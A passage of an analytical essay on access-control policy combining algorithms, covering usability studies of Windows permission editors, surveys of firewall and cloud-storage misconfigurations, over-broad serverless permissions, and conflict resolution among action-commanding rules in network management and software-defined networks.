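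Tschantz and Krishnamurthi suggest that designers could make a safe variant of XACML by removing deny rules. This makes sense when people present their own credentials and can leave some out. However, policy writers would have to express every exclusion as a permission, and company A would need a certificate that someone has no other employer. They doubt that such certificates fully capture the absence of a fact, since a person could hold both the certificate and proof of the opposite. When the company retrieves facts from its own complete records, safety matters less, and a short deny rule may be better.

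Someone protecting a secret may care more that no added rule can turn a deny into a permit, which is the reverse of monotonicity. Deny-overrides guarantees this, but permit-overrides and specificity don't. First-applicable gives both guarantees for rules added at the bottom of the list, because a new last rule affects only requests that no earlier rule covers. It gives neither for rules added higher up. Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, generalises the question to which properties a policy's structure guarantees, however people later extend the policy or settle pending decisions. Gheorghiu objects that existing verification methods require a finished policy, while real policies keep growing.

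Specificity does worst on these properties. It is the only scheme that lacks independent composition, and it offers neither guarantee about added rules. This may matter little if people find exceptions easier to understand than the other schemes. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi make no broad claim about how their properties affect people who read policies by hand, and they call for user studies to find out.

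The choice between deny-overrides and permit-overrides depends on which decisions should stay the same when rules are added later. A hospital may want everyone to keep access to its evacuation plans whatever rules other departments add, while the client in Dana's case wants the ban on outsiders to hold whatever rules are added. No scheme that ignores order can guarantee both. Adding a deny rule to a permit rule produces the same two rules as adding a permit rule to a deny rule, so the same pair would have to result in both permit and deny.

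## Can people tell what a set of rules will decide?

A combining algorithm can have all five of Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's properties and still lead to bad policies if the people who write the rules expect different decisions from the ones they get. Robert Reeder, Lujo Bauer and several colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, studied this problem with Windows file permissions. One of their experiments used the same display for two methods of resolving conflicts, to separate the effect of the method from that of the display.

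### What a list of rules hides

The permission editor in Windows XP shows the rules for only one user or group at a time. *Expandable Grids*, a project page from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, gives the example of a user called Wesley. His own entry lists permission to read a file but not to write to it, yet he can write to it because he belongs to a group that has write permission. CERIAS reports that many people in user studies misread this policy.

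Conflicts make the list more misleading. *Effects of access-control policy conflict-resolution methods on policy-authoring usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) describes a teaching assistant, Jana, who needs to edit a handout. She belongs to one group that is allowed to edit it and another that is denied, so Windows refuses her. The obvious fix, a new rule that permits Jana by name, fails because the group's denial overrides it, yet the permissions editor now lists her as allowed. It takes three mouse clicks to see her effective permissions, meaning what she can do once Windows has combined all the rules. Many participants in the experiment never checked them and thought they had finished.

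Earlier work by Maxion and Reeder (2005) had already found that people have trouble noticing and resolving such conflicts.

### Showing the decisions instead of the rules

Reeder's group designed the Expandable Grid, which displays permissions in a table with users and groups along the top and files and folders down the side. Each cell shows effective permissions, with green for allowed and red for denied. Yellow means that access varies within the group or folder, which the policy author can open to see who has access to what.

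*Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) compared the Grid with the Windows XP editor in a study of 36 people. Endert (2009) describes the participants as engineering undergraduates without experience as system administrators in *Visualization*, a set of seminar slides. The participants read policies, changed them, compared groups and resolved conflicts.

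*Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009) reports the results for nine kinds of task, each with a small and a large policy. People were more accurate with the Grid in 13 of these 18 comparisons, equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. The widest gap in accuracy was 100% against 6%.

However, the Grid in that study also resolved conflicts differently, by giving precedence to the most recent rule. An author who clicked on a red square created the newest rule, so the click always took effect. As Bauer points out, the improvement could have come from the display, the new precedence rule or both.

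### Two precedence rules under one display

Reeder and colleagues therefore ran the 2009 experiment, with 54 students from technical subjects who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. Each person worked in one of three conditions, with 18 people in each:

- the Grid with a new method based on specificity
- the Grid with the Windows method
- the ordinary Windows editor with the Windows method.

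Under the new method, a more specific rule overrides a more general one, with specificity judged by both users and files. Denials win the remaining conflicts, including those where one rule covers a narrower group of users and the other a narrower group of files. Under the Windows method, the rule that is set closer to the file takes precedence, and the denial wins if both rules are set on the same file.

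Participants had to maintain the file server of an invented music department, with about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. They had about ten minutes of training. The experimenter told them that rules combine, so that effective permissions can differ from the rules, but didn't explain how either method resolves conflicts.

Six tasks tested conflict resolution. Charles, a graduate, joins the alumni group, which is denied access to some song lyrics, and he must keep his personal permission to read them. Kent, a demoted teaching assistant, joins a student group and must lose his personal permission to read and change the grades. The two tasks have the same structure but opposite goals. The tasks for Lance and Adria are another such pair. In both, removing someone from one group exposes a conflict between that person's rule for a folder and a different group's rule for one file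 in it. Lance must end up without access, and Adria must end up with it. Jana and Pablo each need a file that one of their groups may use and another may not, so both methods deny them access at first.

The table shows how many of the 18 people in each condition completed each task, converted from the proportions in the report. An answer counted as wrong if it changed anything the task didn't call for.

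| Task | Method that gives the right decision unaided | Grid, specificity | Grid, Windows method | Windows editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | Specificity | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Kent | Windows | 9 | 16 | 14 |
| Lance | Specificity | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Adria | Windows | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Jana | Neither | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Pablo | Neither | 13 | 4 | 7 |
| All six | | 76 of 108 (70%) | 45 of 108 (42%) | 36 of 108 (33%) |

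When both conditions used the Windows method, the Grid raised accuracy by only about 8 percentage points. Replacing the Windows method with specificity added another 29. The difference between the two methods on the Grid was statistically significant on every task except Adria's. It favoured the Windows method on Kent's task and specificity on the other four.

### Why specificity did better

Regrouping the results shows that people did better with specificity only when they had to correct the method's decision. In those cases, they succeeded in 49 of 72 attempts with specificity and 14 of 72 with the Windows method on the Grid. When the method already gave the right decision, they succeeded in 27 of 36 attempts with specificity and 31 of 36 with the Windows method.

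So the advantage of specificity in this experiment was that people could repair its decisions, which is also how Reeder and colleagues explain it. With specificity, clicking on Jana's red square creates a rule about Jana and this one file. That rule is narrower than both group rules, so it takes precedence and the square turns green. With the Windows method, the square stays red. The participant has to remove Jana from the second group, which may change her access to other files, or delete that group's denial, which may give the rest of the group access.

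The comparison isn't purely between specificity and denial, though. In the tasks about Lance and Adria, neither rule is narrower in every respect, so the new method falls back on the denial, while the Windows method applies the rule about the narrower file. Lance's 17 successes are therefore evidence for letting denials win in such cases. Without this pair of tasks, the case for specificity is stronger, with 48 of 72 attempts correct against 23 of 72.

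The type of error matters as well as the number. Jana complains when she can't edit her file, but Kent has no reason to report that he can still change the grades. Half the participants using specificity failed Kent's task, although the Grid displayed his access. Reeder and colleagues acknowledge a slight security risk and expect a display like the Grid to reduce it. That may be good enough for a music department, but half is a high failure rate for a task that consists of taking access away. The scoring doesn't show how many of the nine who failed left Kent with access. The Windows method carries a similar risk in Lance's task, because it lets him read the gradebook until someone corrects his permissions.

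### Whether a better display is enough

In the conference paper that followed, *More than skin deep*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2011) conclude that small changes to the precedence rules can affect usability "in ways that are beyond the power of user interfaces to correct".

Jana's task supports this conclusion up to a point. With the Windows method, 8 people completed it in the old editor and only 2 on the Grid, which always shows her real access. Perhaps the Grid encourages people to click on a square that can't change, whereas the editor at least leads them to the lists of rules. The difference could also be chance, since the researchers didn't test it for statistical significance and each group had only 18 people.

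But a display other than the Grid could respond to the click by naming the group whose denial prevents the change and listing the possible repairs. Reeder and colleagues mention a system of this kind by Cao and Iverson for files shared over the web. The policy author states the decision they want, and the system proposes rules that would produce it. Under the Windows method, though, no display could give Jana a personal exception while both group rules stay as they are, because the method ignores such an exception. A display can show the least harmful workaround, but removing the problem requires a different precedence rule.

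Some mistakes do come mainly from the display. In another task, participants had to make sure that nobody in a group of known troublemakers had access to anything. One member had permission for a folder two levels down. The Windows editor shows the effective permissions of one user on one folder at a time, so checking seven people against 29 folders could take 203 operations. On the Grid, a yellow square shows that somebody has access to something. People did better on this task with the Grid under both methods.

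Inheritance also caused trouble. A file moved in Windows keeps the rules it inherited from its old folder until someone changes its permissions or the new folder's, and then it takes on all the new folder's rules. In one task, participants moved an assignment into a drafts folder, which had a rule denying students access. Anyone who checked right after the move would see that students could still read the file, as the task required, but the denial took effect when participants then gave the teaching assistants permission to edit it. Participants whose version of the Grid immediately applied the new folder's rules did considerably better, but they did worse on a companion task in which the old permissions were the right ones.

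### How far the results reach

The overall significance test seems to treat the six answers from each person as if they came from six different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The tests for single tasks don't have this problem, and a gap of 16 to 2 would be unlikely by chance. The size of the overall advantage is less certain because it depends on the mix of tasks. A company that mostly demotes people like Kent would get worse results from specificity than one that mostly makes exceptions for people like Jana. Reeder and colleagues admit that they had no data on how often each kind of task comes up. They also designed the winning method, though they balanced the tasks so that each method had the advantage in two.

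The experiment left out some of the difficulties of real administration. Participants read the goal on the screen and finished within minutes, whereas an administrator may have to recall why somebody chose a setting months ago. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009), in *Real life challenges in access-control management*, interviewed 13 administrators and found that several people make and implement an organisation's policy, with some deciding on it and others entering it. An exception that one student can easily add and check may puzzle the next person who edits the policy.

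Researchers also have trouble reproducing in the lab how people deal with permissions during other work. *Studying Access-Control Usability in the Lab*, by Vaniea, Bauer and colleagues, describes four studies of a display meant to keep people aware of their policy while they did something else. Problems with the method affected the results of all four.

Evidence from daily use can fill part of this gap. *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2008) compared the policies a group of people ideally wanted for the rooms of an office with the policies they actually set up. Reeder and colleagues cite this study when they warn that people who can't express the policy they want may settle for a looser one.

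Access logs can also reveal permissions that somebody meant to give but forgot. Bauer describes a program that searches the logs of Grey, a system that opens office doors by smartphone. If three of the four people who use room A also use room C, the program suggests that the fourth may need access to C. In a test on 10,911 accesses by 25 people over 16 months, about 70% of the suggestions were right, and they covered about 55% of the missing permissions. In simulation, the method cut the number of long waits at a door by 44%. But it finds only missing permissions, and it could easily suggest letting a contractor like Dana into a room that the company deliberately closes to contractors.

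### An experiment that could settle it

None of these results shows which scheme's decisions people predict best. The Grid displays the decision, so its users don't have to predict it, and nobody told the participants which precedence rule applied. People who write policies as text, as in Cedar or XACML, often have to work out the decision from the rules.

Researchers could test this directly by showing people a short policy, such as the three rules about Dana, and asking them to predict the decision on a series of requests before seeing any answers. One group would work under deny-overrides, another under first match and a third under specificity. Only half of each group would learn its scheme beforehand. Answers from the untaught participants would show which scheme matches people's expectations. The taught participants would show which scheme people can apply correctly, which matters more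 for administrators because they can learn the scheme from a manual.

The same people should then repair some wrong decisions, with and without a display of effective permissions, and return to their policies a few weeks later. The researchers would need to count wrong grants and wrong refusals separately, recruit experienced administrators as well as students, and base the mix of tasks on real records of policy changes. They would also need more people, because reliably telling 80% accuracy from 70% on a single question takes about 290 people per scheme, or fewer if everyone answers many questions.

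Such a test might well find that people predict deny-overrides more accurately, because its rule is short and they can apply it without comparing groups, but that policies using specificity are still easier to repair. A company whose administrators can see effective permissions would then have reason to choose specificity, and one whose staff review policies as text would have reason to choose deny-overrides.

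## What goes wrong in deployed firewalls and cloud policies

Surveys of working firewalls and cloud accounts are better evidence of how common mistakes about precedence are in practice, which laboratory tasks can't show. But the researchers usually had to judge a policy without knowing what its owner wanted.

### Two surveys of corporate firewalls

Companies rarely let outsiders see their firewall rules. Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University got access to some because he had co-founded a company that sells software for auditing them. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), Wool examined 37 rule sets from 2000 and 2001, all for Check Point's FireWall-1. The sets ranged from 5 to 2,671 rules and averaged 144.

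Acting as an outside auditor, Wool checked firewalls for 12 kinds of error that violated accepted industry practice, such as accepting any service from outside or letting people manage the firewall over unencrypted connections. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half the firewalls, and only one firewall had just a single error. Almost 80% of the firewalls both accepted any service from outside and allowed insecure access to the firewall itself.

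Wool's second survey, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), covered 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 for Check Point firewalls and 30 for Cisco's PIX. Eight of the errors on the earlier list were specific to Check Point, so Wool drew up a new list of 36 that could occur on either product. For services that any company has to let through to a few machines, Wool counted an error only if the firewall opened the service to more than 256 addresses, since few networks have that many web or mail servers.

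| What the firewall allowed | Share of the 84 firewalls |
|---|---|
| Email sent straight to the internet from more than 256 addresses | Over 80% |
| Peer-to-peer file sharing with the outside | Over 60% |
| Any service to any destination, in at least one rule | Over 60% |
| Windows file and printer sharing from outside | 42% |

The third row counts rules written in a certain way, whether or not they lead to a wrong decision. The fuller technical report, *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), counts such a rule as an error even if other rules mitigate it. For example, under first match, a deny rule higher in the list may already block the dangerous traffic.

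Both samples came from organisations willing to pay for an audit or for auditing software, and Wool accepts that this may have skewed them towards badly configured firewalls. The rule sets are also more than 20 years old, so the rates are weak evidence about firewalls today.

### What changed between the surveys

In both surveys, more complex rule sets had more errors. The first measured complexity as

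RC = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2,

where an object is a named set of addresses and i is the number of networks connected to the firewall. The number of errors was roughly ln(RC) + 1.5. This measure didn't suit Cisco's firewalls, which have a separate list of rules for each connection, so the second survey replaced it with FC. For a Check Point firewall, FC is the number of rules times the number of connections, plus the number of objects. For a Cisco firewall, it is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50. The number of errors was now roughly 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10, or 14 errors at an FC of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. In both surveys, a tenfold increase in complexity added about a fifth of the errors on the list.

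Wool concludes that administrators can't manage complex rule sets effectively, and recommends giving a new part of the network its own small firewall. But a longer list also has more chances to contain each error, even if its administrator is just as careful. If every rule had an independent 1% chance of introducing a particular error, about 10% of 10-rule lists and 63% of 100-rule lists would contain it. Splitting a list would then spread the same number of errors over several firewalls, although each error might expose a smaller network.

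In the first survey, firewalls running newer software versions had 7.17 errors on average, against 9.63 for older ones. Check Point had switched off three broad built-in rules by default and added a setup wizard that wrote two recommended deny rules. These changes removed only errors that the old defaults had caused, and companies that upgraded an existing rule set kept the old settings. In the second survey, the version made no significant difference. Wool's explanation is that all 36 errors on the new list come from rules that administrators write themselves, and the basic way of writing them hadn't changed.

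The surveys can't show whether firewalls improved overall, because the two lists of errors are so different.

### Storage that anyone can open

Cloud providers store customers' files in containers called buckets. An outsider who knows or guesses a bucket's name can test whether it is open, so researchers can survey buckets without the owners' help.

*There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) tested 240,461 buckets on Amazon's storage service. Anyone could list the files in 11.01% of them, and anyone could write to 2.29%. *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) found 2.1 million buckets on Amazon, Google and Alibaba, partly by using a program that had learned how people name buckets. Anyone could list the files in about 173,000 of them, which is 8%, although the paper reports 13%.

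Companies leave some buckets open on purpose, to host public websites and data. Cable and colleagues therefore looked for file names that suggest private keys, database copies or backups, and found them in 10.6% of the open buckets. They also counted a bucket as misconfigured if strangers could write to it, delete its files or change its permissions.

The newest peer-reviewed survey, *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich, 2025), uses a stricter test, counting only leaked passwords and access keys that the researchers could safely confirm still worked. They started from an index of 453,296 open buckets on four clouds in January 2024 and searched certain file types. They found 215 such leaks, which they treat as a lower bound. They reported 160 to the buckets' owners, and 95 were then fixed. The index lists only open buckets, so it gives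 no error rate, and El Yadmani and colleagues say that nobody knows how many misconfigured buckets exist.

Default deny didn't prevent these exposures. New Amazon buckets were already private when Continella and colleagues did their survey, so an open one usually meant that somebody had granted access. Cable and colleagues blame Amazon's complex permissions, which cover over 100 separate actions, compared with Google's 14. Their figures only partly support this explanation. Among open buckets whose permissions they could read, strangers could write to 13% on Amazon and 6% on Google, but to 57% on Alibaba, which offers only three settings. The Alibaba figure comes from just 123 buckets.

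Cable and colleagues' results do support Saltzer and Schroeder's point that wrong grants go unnoticed. Strangers had left warnings in 4,769 open buckets, yet 46% of the owners kept uploading files afterwards. The researchers also set up 35 vulnerable buckets on Amazon. Uninvited visitors arrived within a day, but Amazon took four months to send a warning.

### Permissions that programs don't use

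Surveys of buckets look only at public access, but a permission can also be too broad for the person or program that holds it. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) measured this in 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs called functions on demand. Their tool, PrivLess, works out from an application's code which AWS permissions its calls need. They count any permission in the application's policy that the code doesn't seem to need as excess.

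PrivLess found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The reported averages are much higher but less reliable, because the paper's introduction gives 419 permissions per application and its results section gives 683.

The 184 applications with wildcards in their lists of actions hold about 98% of all the permissions in the survey. A wildcard is a symbol that stands for many actions at once, such as every action on Amazon's storage service. PrivLess found excess permissions in only 59% of these 184 applications, which seems low for policies that use such broad terms, so 47.7% may be an underestimate.

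Sharing one policy among several functions is another cause, and 88.6% of the applications did this for all their functions. In one to-do application, five functions share six permissions, although each needs only one. An intruder who took over the function that lists tasks could also delete them.

The sample consists of public code from GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, not policies in use in company accounts. Companies may review their policies more carefully, or they may have more old permissions that nobody has removed.

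Vendors of security software publish more dramatic figures. In *How to Determine Your Firewall Rule Set Complexity*, an article for the trade publication eWeek, Wool states that misconfigurations cause more than 95% of firewall breaches. The article contrasts misconfigurations only with flaws in the firewall itself, so the term could cover almost any mistake by an administrator. Yeboah-Duako and Datta repeat a claim that roughly 82% of enterprises report security problems from misconfigured policies, citing a trade magazine and a software vendor's blog, but they don't define misconfiguration. These figures are shares of breaches and of enterprises, so neither measures the share of policies that are wrong.

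### Sorting the causes

Overly broad grants are the most common cause in these surveys. They include wildcards, policies shared among functions, and firewall rules that accept any service. Yeboah-Duako and Datta link the Capital One data breach to an overly broad permission that exposed more than 700 buckets.

Some grants are left over from earlier work or from plans that nobody carried out. In one of the applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied closely, 517 of 570 permissions were for a software-installation tool that the running program didn't need. Another had 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that it never called. In his first survey, Wool found more errors in firewalls on Sun computers and suspected that their longer histories and many administrators were the cause.

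Defaults can also be wrong, as Check Point's built-in rules were. On Cisco's firewalls, a rule that leaves out the port number applies to all ports, and Wool found that this often opened far more than the administrator intended. A default can also change after the customer has accepted it. In December 2021, AWS changed a ready-made policy for its own support staff and accidentally gave them permission to read stored files.

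Misunderstandings about how rules combine are harder to find in the surveys. Two errors in Wool's first list resemble them, but in both the administrator misjudges what a single rule covers, not which of two rules wins. The first is a rule that lets staff connect to "any" destination, intended to give them internet access. It also lets them reach the company's public web servers, and often lets those servers connect to the internal network. In the second, the administrator assumes that a named set of addresses is all on one side of the firewall, but it includes addresses on both sides.

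Among Amazon storage buckets that blocked public listing but had publicly readable permissions, Cable and colleagues found that 5% let anyone change those permissions. A stranger could therefore grant themselves access to list the bucket. These rules don't contradict each other, so a combining algorithm has no conflict to resolve.

### What another combining algorithm could have prevented

Switching AWS to permit-overrides, first match or specificity without changing the rules would not have prevented any of the wrong grants. AWS grants a request only if some rule permits it and none denies it. All the rules that apply to a granted request therefore agree, so the other schemes would grant it too. They might also grant requests that AWS denies.

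AWS usually allows a request if either the user's policy or the resource's policy allows it. If it required both, a bucket's policy alone could no longer make the bucket public. But this would also block public access to every bucket that a company had deliberately made public, since anonymous visitors have no user policy.

The firewall surveys can't be used to estimate how many errors deny-overrides would have prevented. Deny-overrides would block a wrongly accepted packet only if the list already had a deny rule for it, placed too low to take effect. Al-Shaer and Hamed's tool looks for this problem, called shadowing, but Wool doesn't report how often it caused an error.

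The definitions at least suggest that the share is small. Only three of the 36 error definitions in Wool's technical report mention other rules. Two concern firewalls that leave more than 2,000 ports open, usually because a rule accepts all ports and a few deny rules above it close some of them. Those deny rules already take precedence, and the remaining ports would stay open under any combining scheme. The third is a rule that allows any service to any destination, which counts as an error whatever the other rules do.

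A company also couldn't switch a firewall to deny-overrides and keep its existing rules. Many rule lists end with a rule that denies everything. Under deny-overrides, that rule would block all traffic. The administrators would have to rewrite the policy, and nobody knows what mistakes they would make. The same uncertainty limits the result for AWS, because people who could add exceptions more easily might write narrower permissions.

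### Wrong refusals

These surveys were almost certain to miss cases where access was wrongly denied. Wool chose to study errors that let in too much traffic. In a scan of buckets, one closed by mistake looks the same as one that should be private. PrivLess assumes that the developers' policy already grants everything the application needs.

A survey that counts only wrong grants biases any comparison between combining algorithms. Deny-overrides refuses every request on which rules conflict, so its only mistakes on those requests are wrong refusals. The survey would count none of them, even if they kept half the staff from doing their jobs.

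Yeboah-Duako and Datta provide a little evidence on refusals, because they tested whether applications still worked after PrivLess had tightened their policies. They ran 31 functions from four applications under the old and new policies, both on AWS and on an AWS emulator. On AWS, 21 functions behaved the same way under both policies, though some of these failed under both. Nine of the other ten never ran properly because of deployment problems. Across both environments, they found one function that the tighter policy itself had broken, because the function made a call through third-party code that PrivLess couldn't trace.

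Removing at least 83% of the permissions from each application broke only one function. But the test ran each function on chosen inputs, so it could have missed a permission that the program rarely needs. Policies based on past activity have a similar weakness. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) warns that a policy AWS generates from a user's recent activity may be too strict, and suggests loosening it. For example, an accountant who closes the books once a year might lose access because the recent records don't include that work.

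A tool introduced these refusals. To find refusals already in a policy, researchers need to know what people tried to do and whether they should have been able to. Access logs can help, and Bauer's analysis of office-door records, for example, revealed missing permissions.

### The data that would settle the question

A company would need to record, for a random sample of requests, every rule that applied and the final decision. The people responsible for the files or services would then judge whether each decision was right, without seeing which rule determined it. The sample should include many refusals, and the researchers should also ask staff about access they needed but had given up requesting.

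Let W be the set of wrong decisions and C the set of requests on which a permit and a deny conflicted. If the rules stay the same, choosing a different winner can correct only decisions in both sets, so the share of mistakes it could prevent is at most

|W ∩ C| / |W|.

If 1,000 decisions were wrong and only 50 of them involved a conflict, changing the combining algorithm could correct at most 5% of the errors. Researchers could then replay the conflicting requests under deny-overrides, permit-overrides, first match and specificity, and count wrong grants and wrong refusals separately. They would also have to count the previously correct decisions that became wrong under the new algorithm.

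To learn how people would write rules under another scheme, which replaying old requests can't show, a company could assign similar teams to different schemes for a year. It could give the teams equally good displays and training, and have the same reviewers judge a sample of their decisions. Dated records of each rule change would show whether a wrong decision came from a badly written rule, a later addition that conflicted with it, or a permission that nobody removed when a job ended.

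## Do the schemes work when rules command actions?

An access decision has two possible outcomes, so a combining algorithm can settle any conflict by preferring one of them. Rules that command actions allow more outcomes. If one rule commands action a and another commands b, the program can do both, either one, or neither. Often it should do both. When it can't, cancelling one action may leave a job half done, and doing nothing isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

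### Cancelling an action or its cause

Network management programs must react to alarms and failures without waiting for a person. *Conflict Resolution Using Logic Programming* (Chomicki, Lobo and Naqvi, 2003) studies conflicts in the Policy Description Language (PDL), whose event-condition-action rules have the form "event causes action if condition". Bell Labs built a policy server for a slightly larger version of PDL into one of its products. Its policies handled tasks such as switching to backup equipment and controlling congestion.

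A PDL program collects events in batches called epochs and treats all the events in an epoch as simultaneous. An epoch might last a minute in one application and a day in another. Chomicki and colleagues add constraints, which name actions that the program must never perform together. In their simplest example, a rule reserves a conference room for whoever asks. If two people ask in the same epoch, the rule commands two reservations of one room, which this constraint forbids:

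never reserve(U₁) ∧ reserve(U₂) if U₁ ≠ U₂.

Both reservations come from the same rule, and no rule prohibits anything. Deny-overrides, rule order and specificity therefore have nothing to choose between.

A monitor filters the commanded actions so that the rest satisfy every constraint. It changes nothing if there is no conflict, and otherwise it should cancel as little as possible. It can cancel individual actions, or ignore an event and so cancel every action the event caused.

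Chomicki and colleagues show the difference with a shop that has three rules:

- A defective product causes "stop".
- An order causes "mail product".
- An order causes "charge card".

A constraint says never to stop and mail a product together. If an order and a defect occur in the same epoch, the rules command all three actions, and the monitor has these choices:

| Type of monitor | What it cancels | What the program does |
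|---|---|---|
| Action cancellation | Mailing | Stops and charges the card |
| Action cancellation | Stopping | Mails the product and charges the card |
| Event cancellation | The order | Stops |
| Event cancellation | The defect | Mails the product and charges the card |

In the first row, the customer pays for a product that never arrives, although the result satisfies the constraint. Ignoring the order avoids this, because the program then does what it would have done if no order had come in, which the policy's author has presumably already accepted. Chomicki and colleagues call a monitor that does this unobtrusive, because someone who sees only the actions can't tell that there was a conflict. Researchers who want conflicts kept visible would object, with some reason, that the customer isn't told about the ignored order.

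Event cancellation can also cancel too much. If a rule acknowledges every request, the program should send the acknowledgement even when it has to cancel the request's other actions. Chomicki and colleagues conclude that a system needs both types of monitor. They also suggest grouping rules into clusters, so that mailing and charging could succeed or fail together while the program still sends the acknowledgement either way.

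An administrator might instead keep action cancellation and add a constraint against stopping and charging together. But if a completed service call in the same epoch also causes "charge card", the monitor would cancel that charge too, and the customer would get the service call free. An administrator who foresaw this problem could prevent it by giving the two charges different names.

### Choosing which side to keep

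Neither type of monitor determines by itself whether the order or the defect should prevail. Chomicki and colleagues translate the shop's constraint into a logical rule:

block(stop) ∨ block(mail) ← exec(stop) ∧ exec(mail).

If the policy commands both stopping and mailing, the monitor must block at least one. The acceptable solutions to such rules provably correspond exactly to the monitors that block no more than necessary. To give stopping priority, the administrator deletes "block(stop)" from the left side of the rule, and the monitor then always blocks mailing when the two conflict. This form of precedence ranks two actions under one constraint, whereas deny-overrides ranks two effects for every request.

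A system may need a further tie-breaker. *Autonomous Agents Coordination* (2011) describes a supervisor that first cancels the actions of low-priority software agents. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, the supervisor can pick one action at random, or each agent can follow its own directives for such cases.

Some events can't sensibly be ignored. In one of Chomicki and colleagues' rules, dialling and a charge together cause a connection. If the monitor blocks the connection, it has to ignore one of the two events. Because the caller has already dialled, the administrator can mark dialling as persistent, so that the monitor ignores the charge.

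Rules that react to the absence of an event cause more trouble. Suppose a rule puts the warehouse on standby when no orders arrive. If the monitor ignored the only order, it would trigger standby even though an order had arrived. Chomicki and colleagues propose treating an ignored event as undefined, so that it counts as neither having occurred nor not having occurred.

The constraints also apply only within an epoch. If the defect is found one epoch after the order, the program has already mailed the product. Chomicki and colleagues were still working on constraints that span multiple epochs.

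### Three reservations on one link

Some conflicts are about quantity. Suppose an office's internet link carries 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s). One rule reserves 60 Mbit/s when a video conference starts, another reserves 50 for a backup, and a third reserves 45 for a software update. If all three events occur in the same epoch, the rules reserve 155 Mbit/s, which is more than the link can carry.

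The conference and the backup would need 110 Mbit/s together, and the conference and the update would need 105, so neither pair fits. The backup and the update fit because they need only 95. A monitor can keep only the conference, or it can keep the other two. Either choice counts as cancelling no more than necessary, because neither leaves room for another action.

Ranking the conference above the backup and the backup above the update doesn't obviously settle which actions to run, because someone still has to decide whether the conference is worth more than the other two together. Chomicki and colleagues point out that a ranking of actions can be turned into a ranking of sets of actions in several ways, and they leave the choice open. Their version of PDL also can't express "if the total exceeds 100", because its conditions compare only single values. The administrator would have to list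 every combination of actions that exceeds the limit.

A person would probably start the conference and postpone the backup and the update. Cancellation monitors can't do this, but Chomicki and Lobo (2001) describe delay monitors, which delay a conflicting action until it can run without conflict. The backup and the update could then run together after the conference. Delay suits work that is still useful later, as a backup usually is, but not a reservation for a meeting that has already ended.

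Another solution is to run the backup at 40 Mbit/s alongside the conference. Choosing it requires information that a slow backup still works and that a conference at a lower speed may not. The three rules don't contain this information, so an algorithm that only selects among their actions can't find the solution.

### A duty that meets a prohibition

An obligation policy in Ponder can command an action that another policy forbids. For example, one obligation policy has the security administrator disable an account after three failed logins. If a hospital has this policy but also forbids anyone to disable the accounts of doctors on emergency duty, the two policies conflict when somebody enters three wrong passwords for one of those accounts.

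If the prohibition takes precedence, an attacker can keep guessing passwords. If the duty takes precedence, the hospital may lock out a doctor during an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing access relied on somebody noticing a wrong refusal and complaining. That argument is much weaker here because an omitted duty can go unnoticed, just as a wrong grant can. The attacker won't complain that the account is still open, and the doctor may not know about the failed logins.

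Lupu and Sloman's static method would detect this conflict in advance. The hospital could then replace the duty for these accounts with a different one, such as slowing further login attempts and calling the doctor. The new duty is probably better than either original policy, but a combining algorithm can't produce it.

PDL contains only commands, so it has to express prohibitions as commands. Chomicki and colleagues add an action that has no effect, here called "don't disable", and trigger it with the same events that would make disabling wrong. A constraint forbids "disable" and "don't disable" from occurring together, and the administrator gives "don't disable" priority. The result is deny-overrides for a single action. Reversing the priority would make the duty to disable override the prohibition.

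Unlike deny-overrides in an access policy, the monitor can also handle the duty's other actions. Suppose three failed logins also cause the program to write a log entry and email the doctor that the account is closed. If the monitor cancels only "disable", the doctor gets a false email. If it ignores the failed logins, the program doesn't write the log entry either. The hospital wants the entry without the email, so it would have to put the email and "disable" in one cluster and the log entry in another.

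The shop's policy has the same structure in English. Chomicki, in *Conflict Resolution in Policy Management*, states it as a duty to mail the product and charge the card as soon as an order arrives, and a rule against mailing defective products. Taken literally, these sentences require the shop to charge the customer for a defective product it never sends. Most readers would assume that the charge depends on the mailing, but a program needs this stated explicitly.

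### Two programs, one switch

Similar conflicts arise in a software-defined network, where a program called a controller controls how switches handle packets by installing rules in their tables, often through the OpenFlow protocol. Each rule has a pattern, a priority and a list of actions, such as forwarding a packet, rewriting its address or counting it. A switch applies only the highest-priority rule that matches a packet, so its table works by first match.

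Monsanto, Reich and colleagues (2013), in *Composing Software-Defined Networks*, give an example with two independent modules. A monitor counts packets from the address 5.6.7.8. A router forwards packets for 10.0.0.1 through port 1 and packets for 10.0.0.2 through port 2. An operator who wants both could try placing one module's rules above the other's:

| Packet | Monitor's rules on top | Router's rules on top |
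|---|---|---|
| From 5.6.7.8 to 10.0.0.1 | Counted but not forwarded | Forwarded but not counted |
| From 5.6.7.8 to an address the router doesn't list | Counted | Counted |
| From another sender to 10.0.0.1 | Forwarded | Forwarded |

Whichever module's rule comes first, packets that match both rules get only that module's function. Choosing the more specific rule wouldn't help, because one pattern restricts the sender and the other the destination, so neither is narrower. The two actions are compatible, and the rules conflict only because the switch applies just one of them to each packet.

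Monsanto and colleagues solve this with parallel composition, which treats each module as if it had its own copy of the packet. They model a module as a function from a packet to the packets that come out, so that dropping a packet returns the empty set. For modules f and g and a packet p,

(f | g)(p) = f(p) ∪ g(p).

The switch still has only one table, so a compiler must build a table that performs both functions:

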